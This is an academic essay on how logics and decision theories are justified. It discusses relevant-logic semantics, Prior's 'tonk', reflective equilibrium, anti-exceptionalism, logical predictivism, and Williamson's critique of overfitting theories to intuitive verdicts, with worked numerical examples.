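They could have concluded instead that R was missing a theorem. But one reason to blame the semantics does not depend on R. On Urquhart's clause for "or", information supports "B or C" only if it supports B or supports C. But a detective may have good evidence that one of two suspects is guilty and no idea which. Rejecting the clause for that reason would correct a mistake about information, while rejecting it because R lacks the formula would only protect R.

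### What could R be?

In *On the ternary relation and conditionality*, Beall, Brady and colleagues (2011) accepted the general point of van Benthem's complaint and tried to supply the missing meaning by giving three readings of the ternary relation R.

On the first, "If A, then B" means that there are no counterexamples. A counterexample is usually one situation in which A holds and B does not. Here it is a pair of situations, y and z, where A holds in y and B fails in z. Rxyz means that this pair is relevant from the standpoint of x. Jago (2013), in *Recent Work in Relevant Logic*, doubts that we understand what such a pair is, or how a sentence could be true or false at one. Beall and colleagues suggest that information links the two situations. For example, x may contain the law that heavy objects accelerate when dropped near the earth. If someone drops a stone in situation y, we can infer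 that the same world contains a situation z in which the stone accelerates.

The second reading treats a conditional as something we apply. Meyer, in *Ternary relations and relevant semantics*, describes theories as containing laws that take data as input. Rxyz then means that z contains at least everything we get by applying the laws in x to the data in y. This makes good sense of the clause, because if x contains the law A → B and y contains A, then z has to contain B.

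It explains much less about the conditions on R. Suppose a contains only the fact that it is raining, b contains only the law that if it rains, the ground gets wet, and c contains nothing about the ground. Rabc is true because there are no laws in a to apply to b. But applying the law in b to the fact in a gives the fact that the ground is wet, which c lacks, so Rbac is false. The condition that made A → ((A → B) → B) a theorem therefore fails. We could insist that a also contains the law "If rain makes the ground wet, then the ground is wet", but that assumes the theorem we were trying to explain. Beall and colleagues mention that one could treat the fact A as a function that turns A → B into B. They find this natural on the second reading but say the reading does not require it.

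The third reading comes from conditional logics, in which "If A, then B" holds when B holds at all the points relevant to A, such as the closest worlds where A is true. Beall and colleagues prove that this clause is equivalent to the one with the ternary relation, provided that "If A or B, then C" holds exactly when "If A, then C" and "If B, then C" both hold. They impose this requirement partly because violating it is "out of line with our understanding of conditional sentences". So this reading relies on verdicts about conditionals to derive the ternary relation.

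They also offer one idea behind all three readings, relative relative possibility. Rxyz means that z is possible relative to y, relative to x; that is, everything that y requires, according to the constraints at x, holds at z. They stress that what a point requires need not hold at that point. But Raaa, the condition that delivered (A & (A → B)) → B, means that whatever a requires by its own constraints does hold at a. The idea therefore explains why a conditional involves three points but doesn't support this theorem of the logic R.

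This would be a serious failure if the aim were to justify R in particular. But Beall and colleagues mainly want to show that the ternary relation captures something about conditionals in general, and they allow that different readings might support different logics. R faces a further difficulty because it has "A or not A" as a theorem, so the points that determine logical truth must settle every sentence one way or the other. Jago objects that no information or evidence available to people does that. He prefers to treat the points as facts that make sentences true, since a whole world could settle everything.

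### Brady's way out

Ross Brady, another of the eleven, had already begun to lose faith in the approach. He thinks "conditionality" is too broad to justify any particular logic, because the semantics fits systems ranging from very weak relevant logics to classical logic. He also doubts that the semantics reflects how people reason. Someone making a single inference may be thinking that it preserves truth, or that the conclusion is part of what the premises mean, but probably isn't thinking about anything as complicated as the versions of the semantics for "all" and "some".

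Brady chose a concept first and then looked for its logic. He reads A → B as "the meaning of A contains the meaning of B". An early version of his logic included distribution, the principle that "A and either B or C" entails "either A and B, or A and C". Other logicians pointed out that the basic rules for "and" and "or" fix the meanings of those words, and that distribution as an entailment does not follow from them. Brady dropped the entailment but kept a weaker rule that allows the inference. He could not do this within the Routley–Meyer semantics as it stood, because its clauses for "and" and "or" make distribution hold at every point.

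Brady's concept of meaning containment leaves some cases open. Critics deny that the meaning of A contains the meaning of "A or B", since B may be about something unrelated. Brady replies that we should look at what "either ... or" means instead of which letters appear in the formula. This dispute is at least about meaning, so each side can give reasons other than the theorems it wants.

### Dummett's demand and Prior's "tonk"

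Michael Dummett wanted this kind of support for every logical law in dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett thought that a semantic theory should justify the laws by showing how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. A theory of meaning should then justify the semantic theory by explaining what people know when they understand a language. For example, if someone understands "Davidson has a toothache" by knowing that it is true just when Davidson has a toothache, the theory must also explain what having that knowledge consists in.

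Requiring a semantics to explain a logic's verdicts can change which laws we accept. If a mathematical statement is true only when we have a proof of it, as intuitionists hold, we have no guarantee that, for every statement, either it or its negation is true. Anyone who adopts this account of truth has to stop relying on "A or not A", however obvious it seemed.

A simpler proposal is that the rules for using a logical word give it its meaning, so that we need no further justification for them. Arthur Prior produced a famous counterexample in 1960 by introducing the word "tonk" with two rules:

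1. From A, infer "A tonk B".
2. From "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "Snow is white tonk the moon is square" from "Snow is white", and then infer "The moon is square" from that, so anything follows from anything. No truth table fits the rules either, because when A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false. Romero Rodríguez notes that anything follows from anything only if inferences can be chained, and *Talking with Tonkers* disputes the consensus that "tonk" refutes the idea that any set of rules can fix a meaning. But chaining inferences is much of what people use logic for, so most philosophers have looked for a restriction on the rules.

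Nuel Belnap required that a new word not let us prove anything new in the old vocabulary. "Tonk" fails because it lets us infer "The moon is square" from "Snow is white", and neither sentence contains "tonk". Another response is to require harmony between the rules for introducing a word and the rules for eliminating it. The idea goes back to Gerhard Gentzen's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, that introduction rules are in effect definitions and elimination rules are their consequences. The rules for "and" are in harmony. We need both A and B to infer "A and B", so when we later infer B from it, we only get back something we already had. "Tonk" has the introduction rule for "or" and the elimination rule for "and", so we can infer "A tonk B" from A alone and then infer B, which we didn't have.

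Harmony may not yield all the theorems a logician wants. In Gentzen's system, the straightforward rules yield intuitionistic logic, and classical logic needs an extra rule that breaks some of the symmetry. A classical logician has to find a different formulation, give up harmony, or accept a weaker logic.

### Can anyone justify deduction without using it?

Any argument for a basic rule of inference will probably use that rule. *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference* (Gullberg and Lindström 2007) illustrates this with modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "If A, then B". Suppose both premises are true. By the truth table for "if", if "If A, then B" is true, then if A is true, B is true. Applying modus ponens once gives "If A is true, B is true", and applying it again gives "B is true". The argument shows that modus ponens preserves truth, but it uses modus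 ponens twice to do so.

Dummett distinguished arguments meant to persuade from arguments meant to explain. A circular argument for a rule cannot persuade someone who doubts the rule, but it may help someone who already trusts the rule to understand why it works. But bad rules can have circular defenses too. Someone who accepts "tonk" can assume that A is true, infer "A is true tonk 'A tonk B' is true", and then infer that "A tonk B" is true. This appears to show that the first "tonk" rule preserves truth. Gullberg and Lindström answer that a community using "tonk" could infer anything from anything, so it would have no deductive practice to justify.

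That deals with "tonk", but not with disputes between people who can all reason well. For those disputes, Dummett advises against using any disputed law in the semantic theory, which is harder than it sounds. The usual truth-table argument for disjunctive syllogism is that if "A or B" is true and A is false, B must be true. This argument itself uses disjunctive syllogism, so it explains the inference to a classical logician but gives a relevant logician no reason to accept it.

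### A working test

An explanation that only convinces people who already accept a rule may seem no better than a good fit with their verdicts. The difference is that the explanation can turn out badly for them, as it did for Urquhart and for Brady's principle of distribution. This suggests a test of independent motivation, meaning support for a theory that does not consist in its giving the verdicts it was built to give. A semantics passes if:

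1. we can state it without mentioning the verdicts;
2. it could have failed to yield them;
3. it tells us why they hold.

The second requirement is that something other than the verdicts, such as a view about time, information or meaning, fixes the semantics before anyone works out the results. It isn't about chance, since what follows from a semantics is a matter of mathematics. Given Copeland's objection, an explanation can satisfy the third requirement only if it is about the words as people understood them when they gave the verdicts. Some parts of a theory can pass the test while others fail. Reading R as applying laws to data passes for the clause about "if", but not for the condition that lets a and b swap places. The same questions apply to decision theories that rely on conditionals with impossible "if" parts.

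A theory can pass the test and still be wrong. Classical truth tables pass it easily. We can state them without mentioning any disputed inference, they give some results that even their supporters find odd, and they explain why a contradiction entails everything. There is no case in which a contradiction is true, so there is none in which it is true and the conclusion is false. Relevant logicians understand this explanation and still deny that a contradiction about the weather entails anything about the colour of snow.

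## Can reflective equilibrium tell us which logic to accept?

Classical logicians can explain their verdicts and still fail to persuade relevant logicians, so philosophers have looked for other ways to choose between logics. Many now think we should choose a logic much as scientists choose a theory. Philosophers call this view anti-exceptionalism, because its supporters deny that logic is an exception among the disciplines.

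Anti-exceptionalists about logic compare logics much as scientists compare theories, by their simplicity, explanatory power and freedom from ad hoc assumptions. As Ferrari, Martin and Fogliani Sforza (2023) note in *Anti-exceptionalism about logic*, even the most fundamental laws of physics apply only to physical systems, while most people take the laws of logic to apply to everything. Philosophers therefore tended to think that we know the laws of logic by rational insight, or simply by understanding language. Anti-exceptionalists reply that neither account explains how logicians actually disagree. Martin and Hjortland (2022), in *Anti-exceptionalism about logic as tradition rejection*, find the comparison with science too imprecise, and define anti-exceptionalism as the rejection of certain properties that philosophers have traditionally ascribed to logic.

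Saul Kripke questioned whether anyone can adopt a new logical principle. Someone who never infers an instance from a general claim could not learn to do so by being told that every general claim implies its instances. To apply that principle to "All ravens are black", they would already have to infer an instance from a general claim. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that no significant revision of logic faces this problem. Relevant logicians, for example, mostly ask us to stop using a rule.

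### Comparing whole logics

In *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, Woods (2018) distinguishes two ways of revising a logic. We can compare whole existing logics, such as classical and intuitionistic logic, or we can repair our present logic one piece at a time, for example by dropping "A or not A" because of vague words like "bald". Logicians have studied the main rivals for decades and know a lot about what each can prove, whereas the consequences of a new repair are often hard to foresee. Both methods concern the logic we use for reasoning in general. Using a special logic as a tool, such as linear logic for tracking resources, is uncontroversial.

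Comparing whole logics can go wrong because we need a logic to make the comparison. *Logical Partisanhood* (Woods 2018) illustrates this with a relevant logic developed by Neil Tennant. Tennant accepts both the inference from "It is raining" to "It is raining or snow is black" and disjunctive syllogism. But his rules do not let us join the two inferences to get from a contradiction about the weather to "Snow is black".

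This matters for mathematics, where people constantly use one result to prove another, but mathematicians lose no classical conclusions if their premises are consistent. Tennant proved that whenever a conclusion follows classically from some premises, his logic yields either the same conclusion or a contradiction from some of those premises.

Suppose we judge a logic by its strength, meaning how much ordinary mathematics it can prove, and by its informativeness, meaning how much we learn from knowing that something has a proof. A classical logician accepts Tennant's theorem, and so rates classical logic and Tennant's logic about equal in strength. But they rate Tennant's as more informative, because its proofs use only necessary premises, so by these two criteria they should switch to it.

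After switching to Tennant's logic, they have to prove the theorem by its rules. Woods argues that the published proof seems to join proofs in ways that those rules do not automatically allow, and that a fully explicit version might be too long for anyone to produce. Without the theorem, they cannot justifiably say that Tennant's logic recovers ordinary mathematics, so classical logic looks much stronger and they should switch back. Then they can use the theorem again, and the cycle repeats.

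| Logic used to compare | Strength | Informativeness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | About equal | Tennant's is better | Switch to Tennant's |
| Tennant's | Classical is much better | Tennant's is better | Switch to classical |

The cycle depends on weighting a large gap in strength more heavily than the gain in informativeness, and Woods concedes that Tennant may be able to supply the missing proof. But other logicians are in a similar position. Hartry Field, for example, uses classical reasoning to show that a non-classical logic of truth agrees with classical logic within mathematics.

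Woods proposes that we change our logic only if the change looks no worse by the standards of both the old logic and the new one. Classical and intuitionistic logicians share enough methods of proof to make such a comparison. In Tennant's case, a classical logician who follows this rule would keep classical logic. Woods accepts that someone who started with Tennant's logic should keep it too, so the rule stops the cycle without showing which logic is better.

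### Repairing one piece at a time

Reflective equilibrium seems to avoid such cycles because it aims only at agreement between general rules and verdicts about particular inferences. If our rules imply that an inference is valid but we judge that it is not, we can change the rules or discount the verdict. But if every belief about logic is open to revision, we can also deny that the rules have this implication, or deny that the implication conflicts with our verdict. Either denial removes the disagreement and leaves our other beliefs mostly unchanged. Woods compares this to a plumber who looks at a growing puddle and insists that the pipe is fine. Crispin Wright raised the problem in 1986 as an objection to W. V. Quine, who held that any belief can be revised.

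The trolley example shows how much the result depends on keeping logic fixed. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, the person reached a score of 0.994 by accepting the principle against killing and reversing their judgment about the trolley. If they could also change what follows from what, they could reach a perfect score of 1 by accepting the principle and declaring that it implies all three of their original judgments.

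Wright's solution was to exempt part of logic from revision, which means giving up anti-exceptionalism. Arif Ahmed thought this went too far, because every belief may be open to revision in some situation without being open to revision in every situation. That seems right, but we still need to know which beliefs we may revise in which situations.

Refusing to make ad hoc changes may not settle which logic to accept. A change is ad hoc if it explains nothing beyond the problem it was meant to solve, and what explains what depends partly on what implies what. So someone who can revise their beliefs about implication can also revise their beliefs about which changes are ad hoc. Protecting the most obvious implications may not settle it either, because people find some fallacies obvious, and many real disputes are between claims that seem about equally obvious.

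Woods suggests treating ad hoc changes as seriously flawed and judging each change by both the old standards and the new. Denying a plain implication is still ad hoc by the old standards, so the method rules it out. Woods thinks a method with so many constraints is hardly recognisable as reflective equilibrium.

In *Rational Theory Revision in Logic*, Erickson (2025) replies that the freedom to revise is a fault only if logicians are looking for the one true description of a reality independent of us. If they are not, there may be several acceptable equilibria. Erickson also argues, following Michael Resnik, that the community of logicians provides the guidance Woods asks for. Someone who proposes a revision has to persuade others, who may adopt it, develop it as a separate practice or dismiss its inventor as a crank. Intuitionistic logic was accepted as a separate practice because its supporters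 had a reason for the change, namely that mathematical proofs should be constructive.

This explains why logicians rarely deny obvious implications in practice. But if a whole community agreed to overlook a conflict between its rules and its verdicts, the conflict would remain. Erickson has to say either that the community would be mistaken, which requires a standard other than its own approval, or that it would not be mistaken.

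### When ordinary verdicts run out

Dicher, in *Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe*, sets Woods's problem aside by holding the background theory fixed, and argues that the method fails anyway. Many disputes turn on technical details about which ordinary speakers have no verdicts. One example is strict-tolerant logic, in which a sentence can have the value 1, ½ or 0. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a value of at least ½ whenever all its premises have the value 1. In the usual vocabulary of classical logic, exactly the same arguments are valid as in classical logic. The difference appears when we add the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which has the value ½:

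1. "Snow is white, so the liar sentence is true" is valid, because the conclusion never falls below ½.
2. "The liar sentence is true, so snow is black" is valid, because the premise never reaches 1.
3. "Snow is white, so snow is black" is invalid, so we may not chain the two arguments together.

Supporters of strict-tolerant logic say that it is classical logic because it validates the same arguments. Dicher and Paoli think that a logic also includes rules for getting from some valid arguments to others, such as the rule that lets us chain them. On their view, strict-tolerant logic is a different logic, one that tolerates contradictions. Both sides accept the same arguments in the shared vocabulary, so verdicts about particular arguments in that vocabulary cannot settle the dispute.

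Ordinary speakers often chain arguments, using the conclusion of one as a premise in the next. They also move freely between "Snow is white" and "It is true that snow is white". Given the rest of classical logic, anyone who keeps both habits can use the liar sentence to prove anything. They must give up one habit, but the instruction to bring rules and verdicts into agreement does not determine which.

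Dicher finds a similar conflict in the use of "not". People infer A from "not not A", and they give arguments with a single conclusion. These habits clash if we accept Belnap's requirement that adding rules for a word must not let us prove anything new in the old vocabulary. If arguments have one conclusion, the rule for "not not A" helps to prove ((A → B) → A) → A, which does not contain "not" and which the usual rules for "if" cannot prove alone. If we allow arguments with several conclusions, at least one of which must hold, the rules for "if" are enough to prove it and the clash disappears. Only someone who already holds a theory about the meaning of logical words would notice this clash, and the solution also depends mostly on that theory.

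Dicher's last complaint is that the method favours weak logics. J. C. Beall, for example, uses a logic called first-degree entailment, in which a sentence can be both true and false, to defend the doctrine that Christ is both divine and human and so has contradictory attributes. Critics can object that this logic rejects many inferences people naturally accept. A supporter can reply that these inferences are reliable in most subjects, even though logic alone does not make them valid. The same reply works for any inference, so the easiest logic to keep in equilibrium is one in which no argument is valid. Anyone with a very weak logic needs extra rules for mathematics and every other subject, but rejecting the logic for that reason means relying on simplicity rather than agreement with verdicts.

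### Prediction instead of equilibrium

Even when people have verdicts, it is unclear what they are judging. Goodman wrote sometimes of inferences that people accept and sometimes of valid inferences, but "valid" is a technical term. People readily infer "We loaded hay on the truck" from "We loaded the truck with hay", though logicians do not usually count this as a logical inference. The verdicts are therefore better understood as judgments that an inference is acceptable, and logicians need a theory to determine which acceptable inferences are valid because of their form.

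It is also unclear what logicians are testing against people's verdicts. If a logic were only a list of valid forms, they would have to check every form, and hardly anyone has a verdict about ((A → B) → A) → A. A list also could not have unforeseen consequences, which sets of rules often have. To test a logic against ordinary arguments, logicians also need a definition of validity and a way of translating English into symbols.

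Martin and Hjortland (2020), in *Logical Predictivism*, offer an account that fills these gaps. On their view, logicians test a theory by its predictions about which inferences people will accept. A simple case has four steps:

1. Start with proofs that mathematicians accept. To prove "If 3*n* + 2 is odd, then *n* is odd", for instance, they assume that *n* is even and show that 3*n* + 2 is even.
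2. Propose a theory that explains why such proofs work. It might say that every sentence is either true or false but not both, that "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are.
3. Work out what else the theory implies. It makes the inference from A and "If A, then B" to B valid, but not the inference from B and "If A, then B" to A.
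4. Check proofs that played no part in the first step, to see whether mathematicians accept inferences of the valid form and reject those of the invalid form.

The last step guards against a theory that fits only the cases that inspired it. In *The Epistemology of Logic*, Martin defends this account as a description of what logicians do, and some history supports it. From the sixteenth century onwards, scholars knew that Aristotle's logic could not account for some of the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*. They still accepted the proofs but had no better logic, so they kept both until one was developed. This was reasonable, but it was not reflective equilibrium, because they revised neither the theory nor the verdicts.

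Predictivism relies heavily on mathematicians' judgments. Most mathematicians learned to write classical proofs, so an intuitionist can ask whether their training explains their verdicts. Working out what a theory predicts also requires logic, so predictivists still need to answer Woods's problem.

### Rules that speakers already follow

Peregrin and Svoboda, who had defended reflective equilibrium as a method for logic in a 2017 book, deny in *Moderate non-exceptionalism and earthborn logic* that there is a single genuine logic independent of human languages. On their view, speakers already follow rules of inference that nobody laid down, and logicians state these rules, tidy them up and propose them as standards for better argument. Aristotle, for example, knew that people used "all" and "some" in more than one way, and gave the words fixed meanings on which "all" implies "some".

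A majority's verdict on a complicated argument can be wrong. But competent speakers are the highest authority on some simple arguments, because accepting those arguments helps to fix what words like "not" mean. If logicians persuaded everyone to reject one of these simple arguments, they would be changing the meaning of "not" rather than correcting a mistake.

Peregrin and Svoboda can agree with Dicher that ordinary verdicts do not settle technical details, because part of a logician's job is to design a useful tool. Dicher also leans towards seeing logic as a tool, but concludes that the best method is whichever produces the best tool. A drawback of Peregrin and Svoboda's view, which they accept, is that we cannot know which logical theory is right, although we can rule some out. Their defence would also be hard to extend to Newcomb's problem. Competent speakers disagree about the problem,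 so their verdicts can hardly determine what "rational" means.

### Does decision theory have the same problem?

We can use logic to check whether our views about justice are consistent as we revise them, but when we revise logic itself, the standards for judging consistency are also open to revision. Woods suggests that theories of what we ought to do or believe may have the same problem, though it seems worst in logic. David Lewis discussed a related problem about inductive methods in 1971.

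Decision theory is an obvious candidate, since choosing a decision theory is itself a choice. Suppose a follower of CDT learns that a predictor will examine them tomorrow and then set up Newcomb's problem. Today they can commit to following either CDT or EDT, which will help cause the prediction. If the predictor is 99% reliable, committing to EDT is worth $990,000 under CDT's formula, and committing to CDT is worth $11,000. EDT's formula gives the same figures, so both theories recommend committing to EDT, and a rule like Woods's would allow the switch.

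Now suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes. Choosing a theory is then just like choosing boxes in the original problem, so followers of each theory have reason to keep it. This creates no cycle, but neither side can use its own theory to persuade the other.

These calculations show which theory it would be beneficial to follow, not which one is correct. If someone offered ten million dollars to anyone who adopted CDT, both theories would recommend accepting, but the offer would be no evidence for CDT. To find out which theory is correct, people have to weigh arguments, and one-boxers and two-boxers can do that using the same logic, probability theory and arithmetic. A defender of EDT who dislikes its advice about the Smoking Lesion can dispute the probabilities, as the tickle defence does, but cannot deny what the formula implies once the probabilities are settled. Decision theorists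 therefore have fewer ways than logicians to explain away a conflict between a theory and a verdict.

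## When does fitting a theory to verdicts become overfitting?

When decision theorists cannot explain away a conflict between a theory and a verdict, they can still amend the theory until it fits the verdict. Scientists are wary of this because their data usually contain errors, and a theory flexible enough to fit all the data will fit the errors too, which they call overfitting.

Suppose a quantity *y* always equals *x*. A scientist who does not know this measures *y* at five values of *x* and makes one mistake, recording 3 instead of 2 when *x* is 2.

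| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured *y* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

By the usual method of least squares, the straight line closest to these points is *y* = *x* + 0.2, which misses all of them slightly. A more complicated curve passes through all five:

*y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)/4

The added term equals 1 when *x* is 2 and 0 at the other four measured points, so all it does there is reproduce the mistake. At new values of *x* it does a lot of harm:

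| New *x* | True *y* | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 51 |

The line also helps the scientist find the mistake. It misses the third point by 0.8 and the others by only 0.2, so the third measurement is the obvious one to repeat. The curve passes through every point, so it gives no sign of an error.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson uses curves like this to criticise his own discipline in his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. In a draft chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023), he points out that some polynomial with *n* adjustable numbers will pass through any *n* points. Someone who uses as many adjustable numbers as there are points will get a perfect fit whatever the measurements are, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is correct.

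### Ten verdicts

Suppose that each of ten verdicts has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So if people would have adjusted a theory to match the ten verdicts whatever they were, the theory probably matches at least one error. And if philosophers reject every theory that misses a verdict, they have a 65% chance of rejecting a theory that is right about all ten cases. Even with 70 independent verdicts that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all are right is only about 49%. Williamson notes that the theory of knowledge alone has accumulated scores of test cases.

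A perfect match can still be evidence for a theory. Suppose each of ten cases has two options, and people independently judge each case wrongly with probability 0.1. Suppose also that one theory is right about all ten cases and another is wrong about two, and that neither has been adjusted to fit the verdicts. The first matches every verdict only if people make no mistakes, which has probability 0.35. The second matches every verdict only if people are wrong in exactly the two cases where it is wrong, which has probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0043. A perfect match is therefore 81 times as likely under the first theory. How much a match supports a theory depends on how easily the theory could have failed to match.

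The calculation changes if the errors are correlated. In the extreme case, all ten verdicts are right together or wrong together, and the chance that they are all right rises to 90%. But if they are wrong, the error is much harder to notice. If the scientist's instrument always reads 1 too high, the measurements lie exactly on the line *y* = *x* + 1, no point stands out, and repeating them with the same instrument gives the same results. Preferring simple theories doesn't protect us against a shared error like this, though it does protect us against scattered ones.

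90% is also too high for some cases. In the 2020 survey, at most 56% of the philosophers who chose either one box or both in Newcomb's problem can have been right.

### Where verdicts come from

Williamson thinks many verdicts share errors because people reach them in the same way. In *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023), another draft chapter, he argues that we judge cases by heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful. For example, people sniff food to check whether it is safe, but food can go bad without smelling bad. People often use heuristics without knowing it, so the resulting verdicts can seem obvious.

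Williamson cites growing evidence that philosophers and other people reach the same verdicts on most thought experiments. This suggests that philosophers are not just repeating what their teachers told them. But everyone may be using the same heuristic and making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right than it seems.

Many philosophers treat one widely accepted verdict as enough to refute a theory. Williamson calls this method "error-fragile", a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single false verdict can lead them to reject a true theory. Philosophers who instead add an exception to save the theory risk building the false verdict into it.

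Williamson's main example is the attempt to define knowledge. Philosophers once proposed that knowledge is justified true belief. But someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief, and most people judge that this person does not know the time. Edmund Gettier published cases with this structure in 1963. Philosophers responded by adding conditions to the definition, and others found counterexamples to the new versions. The definitions grew longer, but no stable one emerged. Williamson compares this to astronomers adding more and more circles to Ptolemy's model of the planets.

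He does not conclude that philosophers should stop using thought experiments. Our eyes rely on heuristics too, which is why there are visual illusions, but we still learn a great deal by looking.

### A heuristic for "if"

Williamson's most detailed example is the suppositional heuristic, which he thinks is the main way people assess conditionals. Someone using it to assess "If A, then C" supposes that A is true, sees what they then think of C, and takes the same attitude to the whole conditional.

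Suppose Mary has a ticket in a lottery with a million-pound prize. We accept "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money", because when we suppose that she wins, we conclude that she gets the money. We reject "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose". We suspend judgment about "If Mary's ticket wins, she will buy a new house", because we do not know what she would do with the money. Williamson cites extensive psychological evidence that people tend to judge conditionals in this way.

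The heuristic leads to contradictions, even though it seems too sensible to be wrong. Applied to probabilities, it implies that the probability of "If A, then C" equals the probability of C given A, whatever else we are supposing. David Lewis showed in 1976 that this cannot be right in general. A version of his argument uses only a fair die, with A as "It lands on an even number" and C as "It lands on 6".

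1. One of the three even numbers is 6, so the heuristic gives "If A, then C" a probability of 1/3.
2. Suppose that the die lands on 6. Adding the supposition that it lands on an even number leaves C certain, so the conditional has a probability of 1.
3. Suppose instead that it does not land on 6. Then C is impossible whether or not we add A, so the conditional has a probability of 0.
4. The die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 6, so the overall probability of the conditional is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6.

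The same heuristic has given the same conditional two different probabilities.

The heuristic also gives contradictory verdicts on conditionals with impossible "if" parts. Suppose *p* is the largest prime number. Euclid's proof shows that some prime is larger than *p*, so by the heuristic we should accept "If *p* is the largest prime, some prime is larger than *p*". But the second half contradicts what we supposed, so we should also reject the conditional. Williamson thinks mathematicians avoid the problem because they record a refutation as "If A, then not C" and don't need to deny a whole conditional.

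No account of "if" can match all the verdicts of an inconsistent heuristic, so every account will face apparent counterexamples. Williamson uses this to defend the simplest account, on which "If A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. This makes "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" almost certainly true, because her ticket almost certainly won't win. Williamson replies that most people find this absurd because they rely on the heuristic, which often makes a conditional seem less probable than it is on the simple account but never more. In the die example, the simple account makes the conditional true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3.

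Williamson's argument is much better than merely saying that intuitions can be wrong, because he identifies a rule, gives evidence that people use it and shows that some of its results must be false. But he does not show which ones. Someone could accept everything he says about the die and still think that the verdict about Mary's ticket is correct, so his case for the simple account also depends on his other arguments, including how well the account fits mathematical practice.

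### Which complications are worth having?

Williamson accepts that adding something to a theory can be progress. Kripke's semantics for modal logic added possible worlds and a relation between them, and linguists, computer scientists and economists soon found uses for it. For contrast, Williamson invents a "politeness logic", in which an argument is valid only if the conclusion is no ruder than the rudest premise. In this logic, we can't infer "A or B" from A when B is ruder than A. It is easy to build a semantics for this logic, so the fact that a logic has a semantics proves little.

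Daniel Greco's *Biting Bullets* gives an example closer to decision theory. Decision theorists usually model an agent's beliefs as a set of possibilities, each with a probability. If someone learns that a die has landed on a prime number, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 each rise from 1/6 to 1/3. A bet that pays $6 if the die landed on 2 therefore rises in value from $1 to $2. Some people are unsure whether 4 is prime, and the model cannot represent them.

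We can allow for uncertainty about which numbers are prime by doubling the number of possibilities, so that for each number there is one possibility in which it is prime and one in which it is not. Learning that the die landed on a prime number then tells us nothing about which number it was, unless we specify by hand what the person thinks is prime. The model can describe any pattern of belief, so we can no longer use it to work out how a person should bet. Greco prefers a theory that gets some of the data wrong to one that explains none of them. In his review of Williamson's book, *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (Greco 2025), he describes Williamson as a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who keeps a simple theory and accepts its strange consequences.

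It is often harder to tell whether a theory has become too flexible. Kit Fine defends a semantics in which some states of the world make a sentence true and others make it false. Williamson objects that specifying the two kinds of state separately adds needless freedom, since someone who learns what would make a sentence true normally knows what would make it false. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* (Fine 2026), Fine suggests connecting the two for the simplest sentences through a relation of exclusion, as when a patch's being red excludes its being green. He argues that exclusion is a constant, like the speed of light, and that nobody may adjust it to fit the data. Williamson's preferred semantics also needs a constant, the set of all possible worlds.

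Williamson replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that even a constant leaves room for adjustment if we do not know its value. For example, physicists could keep adding tiny, hidden dimensions of space to explain awkward results, even though the real number of dimensions is fixed. He also says that overfitting comes in degrees and that Fine's theory is far from the worst case.

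CDT's verdicts also depend on how we read counterfactuals such as "if I were to take one box." A theorist who uses the same reading in every case is treating it as a constant. If they instead choose whichever reading gives the intuitive verdict in each case, they can match almost any set of verdicts.

The preference for simplicity also needs a defence. The straight line did well in the opening example because *y* did equal *x*. If the true relation had been the complicated curve, the line would have given terrible predictions. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to prefer simple theories. Williamson points to the success of this preference in science. He rightly says that any scientist accused of overfitting could reply that their subject is just very complicated, but sometimes that reply would be correct.

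It is not clear how to measure simplicity. Williamson admits that counting adjustable numbers is a rough guide at best. A wave needs only three, for its height, frequency and position, while a cubic equation needs four. But a wave with a high enough frequency can fit all sorts of data that have nothing to do with waves.

### Can blaming a heuristic protect any theory?

If a theorist can dismiss every unwelcome verdict as the product of a heuristic, no verdict can count against their theory. One-boxers could say that two-boxers are misapplying the rule "What's done is done", and two-boxers could say that one-boxers are misapplying "Copy whoever does well". Both rules are useful in everyday life, and both explanations sound plausible.

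Williamson has an answer to this, which he gives while discussing whether a heuristic might explain away Gettier's cases. Anyone who wants to defend the old definition of knowledge in this way has to do four things:

1. Say what the heuristic is.
2. Give independent evidence that people use it.
3. Show how it produces the verdict.
4. Explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief, when people do not use the word that way in these cases.

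He knows of no promising attempt to do any of them, and he thinks the verdict about Gettier's cases is correct. The suppositional heuristic does much better on the first three. For Newcomb's problem, the two rules above meet the first requirement and perhaps the third. But each side would still need evidence that its opponents use the rule it blames, and would have to show, without assuming its own answer, that the rule fails in this case.

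Ichikawa argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that philosophers often underestimate how hard it is to explain an intuition away, and that they exaggerate how important it is to do so. This seems right if a verdict is only one piece of evidence. A theory with enough other support can still be justified when it conflicts with a few verdicts that no one has explained away, just as the straight line was the better theory even before anyone knew why the third measurement was wrong.

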